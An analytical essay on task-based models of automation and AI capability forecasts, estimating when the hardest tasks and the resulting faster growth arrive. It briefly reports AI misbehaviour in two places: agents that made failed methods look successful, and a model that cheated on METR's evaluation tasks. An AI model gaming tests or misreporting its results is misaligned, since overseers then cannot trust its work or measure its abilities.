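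The 29.7% doesn't mean that AI can do 30% of research, because a perfect result is often impossible and the reviewers kept only tasks that leading models found hard. The low pre-training scores are more informative, because they suggest that AI research has its own tail of hard tasks. Epoch AI has made a first list of over sixty research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings are judgements, but a list like this could eventually replace the research distribution Γ that Korinek and Suh had to assume.

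Both tests also give the agent a score to improve. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies with no such score. In each, agents took on the central question of an unpublished paper, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

Evidence from Anthropic, a leading developer, much more strongly supports rapid acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR studied the company's research for 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other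 companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't fully check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Still, the estimate surprised well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

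The two kinds of evidence are compatible if AI does most of the engineering while people choose the direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes roughly that division of labour. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and in the second quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

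METR's Thomas Kwa considers the case where all work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. A team that used to spend half its time on that other work could then at most double its output, even if coding became instant. An eightfold increase in code exceeds that limit, so either the bottleneck isn't strict or much of the extra code is for work that nobody would have bothered with before. Anthropic gives examples of such work, including long-postponed repairs.

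The remaining human tasks may not limit research very tightly. In Korinek and Suh's production function, if people keep 5% of research tasks and all researchers move to them, unlimited computing power could raise research output 400-fold at σ = 0.5, and 42-fold even at σ = 0.2. A shortage of chips for experiments would probably slow research long before output rose that much. But if the human share stops falling, research speeds up enormously and then can't speed up further without more researchers or more productive ones. The formula therefore doesn't support Anthropic's argument that acceleration would keep compounding even if Claude never learned to choose good research problems.

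Faster research also has a limited effect in a long tail. In the tail of the invented mixture distribution, doubling the frontier's speed raises the ceiling's growth only from 4% to 8% a year. METR measured its doubling on well-defined tasks, and tasks in the tail may benefit least.

### Getting around a hard task

In GATE, using more compute to run a model can replace up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute. This moves the effective frontier forward once, without changing its speed or the hazard rate. Under the exponential distribution with a median of five orders of magnitude, it brings 29% of the remaining tasks within reach. In the mixture's tail, it brings only 5% within reach, and all of those tasks take a lot of compute to perform.

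In one case, Anthropic gave a group of AI agents an open problem in AI safety, how to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using a modest amount of computing power, about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

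Firms can also redesign production so that nobody needs to do the hard task. In the accounting office, negotiating with a tax inspector was a hundred times harder than answering clients' questions. If the tax authority filled in every return from records that both sides accepted, there would be little to negotiate. Calming a client who faces financial ruin would be harder to eliminate, although better warnings might make it less common.

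In the model, designing out a task raises the ceiling exactly as much as automating it would. Designing out half of the remaining tasks quadruples the ceiling at σ = 0.5. There is little data on how often firms do this. Jones and Tonetti's survey omits tasks that firms eliminated between 1950 and today, because it covers only tasks that existed at both dates.

Coey suggests that people and machines could also do the bottleneck tasks together. People would keep these tasks but become more productive at them, and the ceiling would rise in the same proportion. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 on making a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. If every remaining task sped up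 this much, the ceiling would rise by 80% without machines taking over any of them. But this was a pilot on one task with a measurable goal, which is unlikely to be typical of the hardest tasks.

### A hazard rate that doubles every decade

Two scenarios that start from Jones and Tonetti's figures for 2023 show how much a changing tail matters. At the start, machines do 81% of tasks, 1.7% of the remaining tasks become automated each year, and σ is 0.3. The frontier moves at a constant speed in both scenarios. The hazard rate stays constant in the first and doubles every decade in the second, perhaps because developers get better at aiming research at hard tasks.

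| Years after 2023 | Automation share, constant hazard rate | Automation share, doubling hazard rate | Ceiling growth, constant | Ceiling growth, doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 81% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 84% | 85% | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 86% | 91% | 2.4% | 9.7% |
| 30 | 89% | 97% | 2.4% | 19% |
| 40 | 90% | 99.5% | 2.4% | 39% |

Reaching 99% automation takes 173 years with a constant hazard rate and 37 years with a doubling one. In the doubling case, the output ceiling's growth passes 18% a year after 29 years and 30% after 36. Actual output would probably fall behind the ceiling before its growth reaches 30%, because capital accumulation in Korinek and Suh's calibration can't support growth above 18% a year.

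After the first decade, the two automation shares differ by only about one percentage point, too little for any survey of tasks to detect reliably, but the ceiling's growth rate has doubled. If output kept up with the ceiling, the change would show up in ordinary growth statistics long before it showed up in a count of tasks.

If the hazard rate instead halved every decade, machines would never do more than about 85% of tasks, and the ceiling would rise by only 42% in total. The long-run outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the rate doubles or halves each decade. Measurements since 1950 show neither pattern, so a modeller who assumes one needs a reason to think that AI will differ from past automation.

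### Tasks that lack training data

One such reason could be data. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, replace the fixed ranking by compute with a model in which machines learn each task from records of people and machines doing it. With D units of data on a task, a machine's productivity at the task is

$$\psi = f\,D^{\eta}$$

where f measures how useful the data is and η, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns diminish. Every unit of the task that anyone produces adds a unit of data. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, firms use whichever is cheaper, a machine or a worker.

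When σ is below 1, machines eventually take over almost every task. Suppose automation stopped at some share of tasks. Machines would keep improving at the tasks they already did, which would make the remaining tasks scarcer and raise wages relative to the cost of a machine. People doing the remaining tasks would also generate data on them, which would make machines better at those tasks. Eventually a machine would become cheaper than a worker, and automation would resume. The paper describes this by saying that labour "trains its own replacement". Wages rise at first and then level off.

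The last tasks can take an extremely long time, however. If the economy's stock of machines is fixed, the share of tasks left to people eventually falls in proportion to

$$t^{-\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}}$$

where t is time. With η = 0.2, the value in Farboodi and colleagues' illustrations, the exponent is −0.25. Halving the remaining share then takes 16 times as long as the economy has already taken, roughly speaking, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as long. The fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each year is about 0.25/t, so it keeps falling. If the frontier moved at a steady speed, this would be a thicker tail than the exponential one behind the constant-fraction rule. Early on, by contrast, automation advances in a nearly straight line, and in one simulation it slows visibly only after about 95% of tasks.

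This slow finish depends on the stock of machines being fixed. When households can save and build more machines, output explodes in finite time, even if tasks are strong complements and the returns to data diminish steeply. More machines produce more output, which generates more data and makes it worthwhile to build even more machines. Wages stagnate despite the growth in output.

Data from one task may also help with another, as when training on mathematics improves a model's general reasoning. If data from every task can help with every other through some chain of related tasks, machines eventually take over almost all tasks at any σ, though this can be slow. Farboodi and colleagues describe a data-rich core of closely related tasks that machines take over quickly, while weakly connected tasks are automated later, once useful data reaches them.

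Their model also weakens the case that high wages will direct research to the right tasks. A firm that performs a data-poor task creates data that others will use later, but it ignores the benefit to them. When tasks are complements, a planner would initially shift more machines to data-poor tasks than the market does. Some companies already hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to create training data that production doesn't supply.

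The model assumes that all work leaves usable records, which is probably too optimistic. Few accountants, for example, record themselves calming a client. Even where recording is possible, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two delays in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that more computing power wouldn't remove. Systems such as driverless cars have to encounter failures in the real world before they can learn from them, and people may not want to be test subjects. For tasks like these, the frontier can't advance faster than the data becomes available.

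### Tasks that stay with people, and tasks that appear

If law or preference reserves some tasks for people, such as the work of judges and priests, the hazard rate eventually falls to zero. This puts a ceiling on output, but the ceiling can be a long way off. If machines do 81% of tasks now and society reserves 3% for people, the ceiling can still rise 40-fold at σ = 0.5 and 14-fold at σ = 0.3, provided the entire workforce moves into the reserved tasks. If displaced workers couldn't move, it would rise only about sixfold or twofold, respectively. A small set of reserved tasks therefore wouldn't prevent a period of explosive growth if workers could move, though it could bring that growth to an end.

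Which tasks society reserves for people also matters. In Restrepo's terms, a judge's work is a bottleneck, because a factory may be unable to open until a judge settles a dispute over its land. A priest's work is probably supplementary, because other production doesn't depend on it. Preferences for human workers are a weaker barrier to automation than laws, because some customers who want a person will accept a machine once the person costs a hundred times more.

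New tasks could keep people busy without any such rule. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, machines are taking over 1.7% of the remaining 19% of tasks each year, or 0.32% of all tasks. If new human tasks replaced old automated ones at the same rate, about one a year for every 310 tasks in the economy, automation could continue indefinitely without reducing the human share.

This would end the growth that comes from concentrating workers in fewer tasks, but total growth might not slow. Firms usually add a task because it makes the product better or cheaper, which would raise general productivity, A, in the model. The net effect depends on whether this gain is larger than the loss, which can't be determined from models with a fixed list of tasks.

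Rising standards have a clearer effect. If machines make the routine part of a job cheap, customers and managers may demand more from the human part, so that each unit of it takes more work. This lowers people's productivity at the remaining tasks and reduces the ceiling's growth by the same amount. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, output grows about 2% a year, and standards that required 2% more human work per unit each year would cancel that growth. Some of the extra work would improve quality in ways that output statistics often miss.

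Checking AI's work may be an early example of a task that holds back automation. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Claude can do some of the review, but Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Owen and Bye had to check every result their agents reported, because the agents had made failed methods look successful.

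## What do forecasts of AI capability imply for the hardest tasks?

Forecasters seldom predict the automation share itself. They predict how much computing power developers will have, or how long a task AI will be able to finish. Either forecast gives a speed for the capability frontier. To get dates for 50%, 90% and 99% automation, a modeller also has to assume how far the frontier is from the first tasks and how the remaining tasks are spread out. ("Automated" again means that machines can do the task.)

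### From computing power to dates

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates of this reduction. Epoch AI finds that the requirement halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a threefold gain, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed fourfold in 2025. These estimates don't all measure the same thing, since Gundlach and colleagues inferred theirs from falling prices, while Epoch AI looked at training. Combined with the growth in training compute, the lowest estimate implies that effective compute grows by about 1.15 orders of magnitude a year.

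Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year (0.4 orders of magnitude) since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but these aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Davidson's best guess for the FLOP gap was four orders of magnitude. Crossing it takes four years at one order of magnitude a year and ten years at 0.4. The ten-year figure is probably too pessimistic because it is based on growth in chip capacity rather than effective training compute. Chip capacity leaves out better algorithms and includes chips that run finished models as well as chips that train new ones. Developers can also make their largest training runs grow faster than the chip supply by using a bigger share of it or training for longer.

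Both of those ways to increase training compute have limits. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that training can't take a growing fraction of the world's chips indefinitely. Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027. It thinks runs longer than that make little economic sense.

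| Assumption | Orders of magnitude a year | Years to cross a gap of four |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute and algorithms improve at current rates | 1.15 | 3.5 |
| The same, but training runs stop getting longer | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Training compute grows only as fast as chip sales | 0.85 | 4.7 |
| Spending stops growing, and chips only get cheaper | 0.62 | 6.4 |
| Chip sales alone, with no better algorithms | 0.40 | 10 |

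Current rates would be expensive to keep up. Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, and four more years at that pace would multiply the cost of a run by 150. Spending has kept rising so far. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If spending leveled off, algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers need chips to test new ones. The 6.4 years may therefore be optimistic.

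We can convert these speeds into calendar dates using GATE's default thresholds. The largest training run in early 2025 was 10.8 orders of magnitude below the threshold for full automation, and the frontier has gained about 2.2 orders of magnitude since then, at 1.15 a year. The next table continues from the end of 2026. In its last column, the difficulty of the final tenth of tasks follows the exponential tail described earlier for GATE, with an average extra difficulty of five orders of magnitude.

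| Frontier's speed from 2027 | 50% of tasks | 90% | 99%, tasks spread evenly | 99%, long tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 a year | 2031 | 2033 | 2034 | 2043 |
| 0.85 a year | 2033 | 2036 | 2037 | 2049 |
| 0.40 a year | 2040 | 2046 | 2048 | 2075 |

If tasks are spread evenly in difficulty, slowing the frontier from 1.15 to 0.85 delays 99% automation by about three years. Adding the tail of very hard tasks delays it by more than nine years, even at the higher speed. Forecasts of computing power do not show whether to include that tail.

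The distance to the first tasks is also a guess. GATE lets users set the requirement for full automation from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. At 1.15 orders of magnitude a year, crossing that range takes seven years. The long-tail dates are too early under GATE's assumptions, because its limits on hardware and software would stop the frontier before it reached 99%.

Computing power is also an imperfect guide to how fast the best models improve. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training had gained six points a year. Training compute followed much the same trend throughout, so a forecast based on it alone would probably have missed the acceleration.

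### From task length to dates

The other common method extrapolates METR's time horizon, the time a human needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours at the end of 2026 and doubles every four months, slightly slower than the latest reported pace of once every 3.6 months.

The modeller must also assume a distribution of task lengths. For example, half of all computer tasks might take a person less than a working day (8 hours), 90% less than a working month (168 hours), and 99% less than a working year (2,000 hours). These numbers are invented, but they fit a bell curve in the logarithm of task length.

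The dates also depend on the required success rate. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, so tasks had to be 5.5 times shorter to reach the higher success rate. In METR's formula, that ratio gives a slope k of about 0.81, which implies that tasks have to be about 280 times shorter than the 50% horizon to reach 99%.

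| Required success rate | 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Already reached | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| 80% | January 2027 | July 2028 | September 2029 |
| 99% | December 2028 | May 2030 | August 2031 |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% delays every milestone by 33 months, but going from 90% of tasks to 99% of tasks takes 14 months in every row.

That last stretch takes longer if the hardest tasks also require the highest reliability. If firms accept 80% success on the first nine tenths of tasks but need 99% on the hardest ones, it lasts 37 months, from July 2028 to August 2031. This seems more realistic than a single standard for all work, since a firm can accept a draft memo that is wrong one time in five but can't run its payroll with that error rate.

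The 99% row is the least reliable. METR (2026) explains in its notes on the method's limits that its curve has only two parameters, too few to fit the top and bottom separately. A model that gets better at very long tasks can therefore have a lower 80% horizon. An estimate for 99% success is even further from the data.

The starting point is also uncertain. R&D World reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any other public model METR had evaluated. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if those attempts were left out, with a confidence interval for that last estimate of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. At four months per doubling, the difference between 11 and 270 hours is about 18 months of progress.

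The figures for how long people take on long tasks are also unreliable. In the January version of its test, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

Errors like these move all the dates together, though, so they don't create a long tail. It is hard to get a long tail from task length at all. A working life is about 80,000 hours. If the trend continued, the 50% horizon would reach that length in 2030 and the 99% horizon in 2033. Someone who trusts the trend but expects people to be doing essential work in 2050 must think that work is hard for some reason other than length, such as needing a body, a customer's trust or data that nobody has collected.

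The other possibility is that the trend stops being exponential. METR compared an exponential curve with a straight line and a hyperbola and found that the exponential fitted much better. METR did not fit an S-shaped curve, because the data show no sign of slowing and small differences in the early part of such a curve can imply very different ceilings. Capability forecasters therefore struggle to locate a ceiling, just as automation modellers struggle to locate the hardest task.

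Ramez Naam thinks AI is already progressing more slowly on real work. By his figures, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work was only about 12 minutes in September, and he says it grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. With the same invented task lengths, a horizon that started at 12 minutes and doubled every four months would cover 90% of tasks in late 2029 and 99% in early 2031. If each doubling took eight months, the dates would be 2033 and 2035.

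A low starting point for AI capability only delays the automation of the hardest tasks, while a slower trend also spreads it over a longer period. With a doubling time of eight months, the final stretch of automation takes 29 months instead of 14. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a slower trend, but more data of this kind would be very useful because it measures the work a firm actually wants done.

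### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The best-known survey of AI researchers gives two dates, 69 years apart, that could each be read as an estimate of when AI will be able to do the hardest tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others the same about every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116.

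The 69 years between those dates are not an estimate of how long the last tasks will take to automate. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap either, because both questions were about feasibility.

The difference between forecasts for all occupations and forecasts for every task is mostly an effect of framing. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered particular ones, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. That probably brought hard cases to mind, whereas "every task" may suggest a single very capable machine. If so, a forecaster who gives a date for AI that can do everything may not have thought much about the hardest tasks.

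The form of the question had a smaller framing effect. Researchers asked for the year matching a given probability predicted earlier dates than those asked for the probability by a given year.

The answers were also unstable over time. In a similar survey a year earlier, the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so they moved by 13 and 48 years between surveys. In the 2023 survey, researchers also gave a 10% chance that all occupations would be automatable by 2037. The 79 years between that date and the 50% date show how unsure they were as a group.

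The survey predates most of the models discussed here, and forecasts made since then have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

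Ajeya Cotra also underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, she guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that this forecast already looked much too conservative. The working-week horizon reported in November is at the top of her January range.

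These results are a good reason to discount forecasts of slow progress at the frontier. They are much weaker evidence about the hardest tasks, because forecasts about those tasks cannot be checked yet.

### Forecasters who expect little or no tail

The shortest published timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not use both. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work, including the hardest tasks, before 2028.

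The forecasters had expected slower progress as recently as August, when Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. METR's estimate that AI was accelerating Anthropic's progress changed their minds most. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times faster. Even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that much acceleration in November below 4%.

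The new dates come from several methods. One extrapolates the growth in AI's research judgement and gives a date by the end of 2027. Another extrapolates researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work and gives mid-2028. A third starts from an Anthropic graph of how many research tasks have reached each level of automation and gives late 2027.

Of these, extending Anthropic's graph comes closest to forecasting the automation share, but like all such forecasts, it can miss a slowdown. In the invented mixture distribution, the share rises in a nearly straight line past 80% and then almost stops. Someone who extended the line just before the slowdown would have expected full automation within two years.

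The group's earlier forecasts depended on choosing a time horizon at which AI could replace all of a company's programmers. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo cut his requirement from an 80% time horizon of three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. His median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of this change and partly because the time-horizon trend had sped up.

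That threshold is in effect an estimate, based on judgement, of how difficult the hardest programming tasks are. By August, the group doubted the whole approach. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that it is unclear which time horizon would be enough, or even whether any finite one would. If none would, the horizon could double forever without programming being fully automated. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, which avoids choosing a horizon but still requires choosing the level of speedup that counts as full automation.

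The forecasts in *AI 2027* have a decent record on speed, though they predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. A preliminary update in July raised the estimate to about 75%.

### Forecasters who leave people something to do

OpenAI says it reached its goal of an automated "research intern" in September 2026, a system that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a considerably weaker target than a superhuman AI researcher. OpenAI describes this as a system that works under human supervision, and people at the company still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to deploy a model. A tail of hard research tasks could therefore remain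 even if the company meets its target on time.

A METR researcher's median forecast is that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032, according to the newsletter Natural 20. Few forecasts give a date for 99%. This one comes from a model that METR (2026) describes as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's. The model dates from February, before METR's finding about Anthropic, so an updated version might well give an earlier year. It also covers only AI research, where developers have the data, the expertise and a strong incentive to automate their own work.

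In a forecast published in February, Anson Ho of Epoch AI expects AI to take over large parts of his present work between 2027 and 2029. He expects to spend "a handful more years" on whatever remains, such as managing several AIs, dealing with their odd weaknesses and working on vaguer problems, before AI can do the whole job. He warns that people who reduce a job to one activity and predict when AI will master that activity will usually name too early a date.

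That is a fair criticism of most conversions from capability to automation, including the two above, because they start from a fixed list. But Ho's "handful" is also a guess, made when the best measured horizon was about five hours. Progress since then has been faster than the two doublings a year he assumed.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend mainly on changes in people and organisations. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on METR's open-ended tasks.

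In their view, some tasks may be automated late for either of two reasons. Machines may take a long time to become capable of open-ended tasks, and firms may be slow to hand over tasks that machines can already do. Only the first delay reflects the difficulty distribution Φ. Much faster progress in AI would shorten that delay, but might do little to speed up adoption by firms.

### When growth would speed up

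If tasks are spread evenly on the logarithmic scale up to a hardest one, a date for full automation also gives a date for explosive growth. The output ceiling's growth rate depends only on σ and the number of years left, and it passes 30% a year when the time left is

$$\frac{1}{0.3\,(1-\sigma)}$$

years. At σ = 0.5 that is 6.7 years before full automation, whatever the frontier's speed. If machines could do every task in 2047, the survey's date, the ceiling's growth would become explosive around 2040. On GATE's thresholds and current growth in effective compute, the ceiling's growth would be explosive as soon as automation started to rise, in 2029.

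The AI Futures Project's dates are much earlier, but they are for white-collar work. Jones and Tonetti's formula, which assumes that displaced workers stay idle, implies that even infinite productivity at all cognitive work would raise output by only 19% at σ = 0.3 or 50% at σ = 0.5. Spread over five years, that gain would add about 3.5 or 8.4 percentage points a year to growth. This would be extraordinary by historical standards, but the extra growth would end unless machines also took over physical work. To get explosive growth from these forecasts, or from those based on time horizons, a modeller has to add an assumption about how soon very capable AI could design and build enough robots.

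Growth can be fast even with a long tail of hard tasks. In the GATE example with a tail, machines don't reach 99% of tasks until 2043 at the earliest. But while they automate the tail, the ceiling rises 46% a year at σ = 0.5 if the frontier gains 1.15 orders of magnitude a year, and 16% a year if it gains 0.4.

Even a much longer tail can allow fairly fast growth. Suppose, despite the problem with the survey, that machines could do 90% of tasks in 2047 and 99% in 2116. The remaining share would then shrink by 3.3% a year, and the ceiling would rise 6.7% a year for seven decades. That is more than three times the usual American growth rate, though far from explosive.

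Slow adoption could hold growth down much more. If firms continue to automate 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, as Jones and Tonetti estimate they have since 1950, automation raises the ceiling by only 2.4% a year at σ = 0.3, even if AI could already do everything. Potlogea and Ho cite a still lower forecast from Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP in total over ten years. A forecast of AI capability can't refute such an estimate, because the estimate depends on which tasks firms find worth automating and how soon they automate them.
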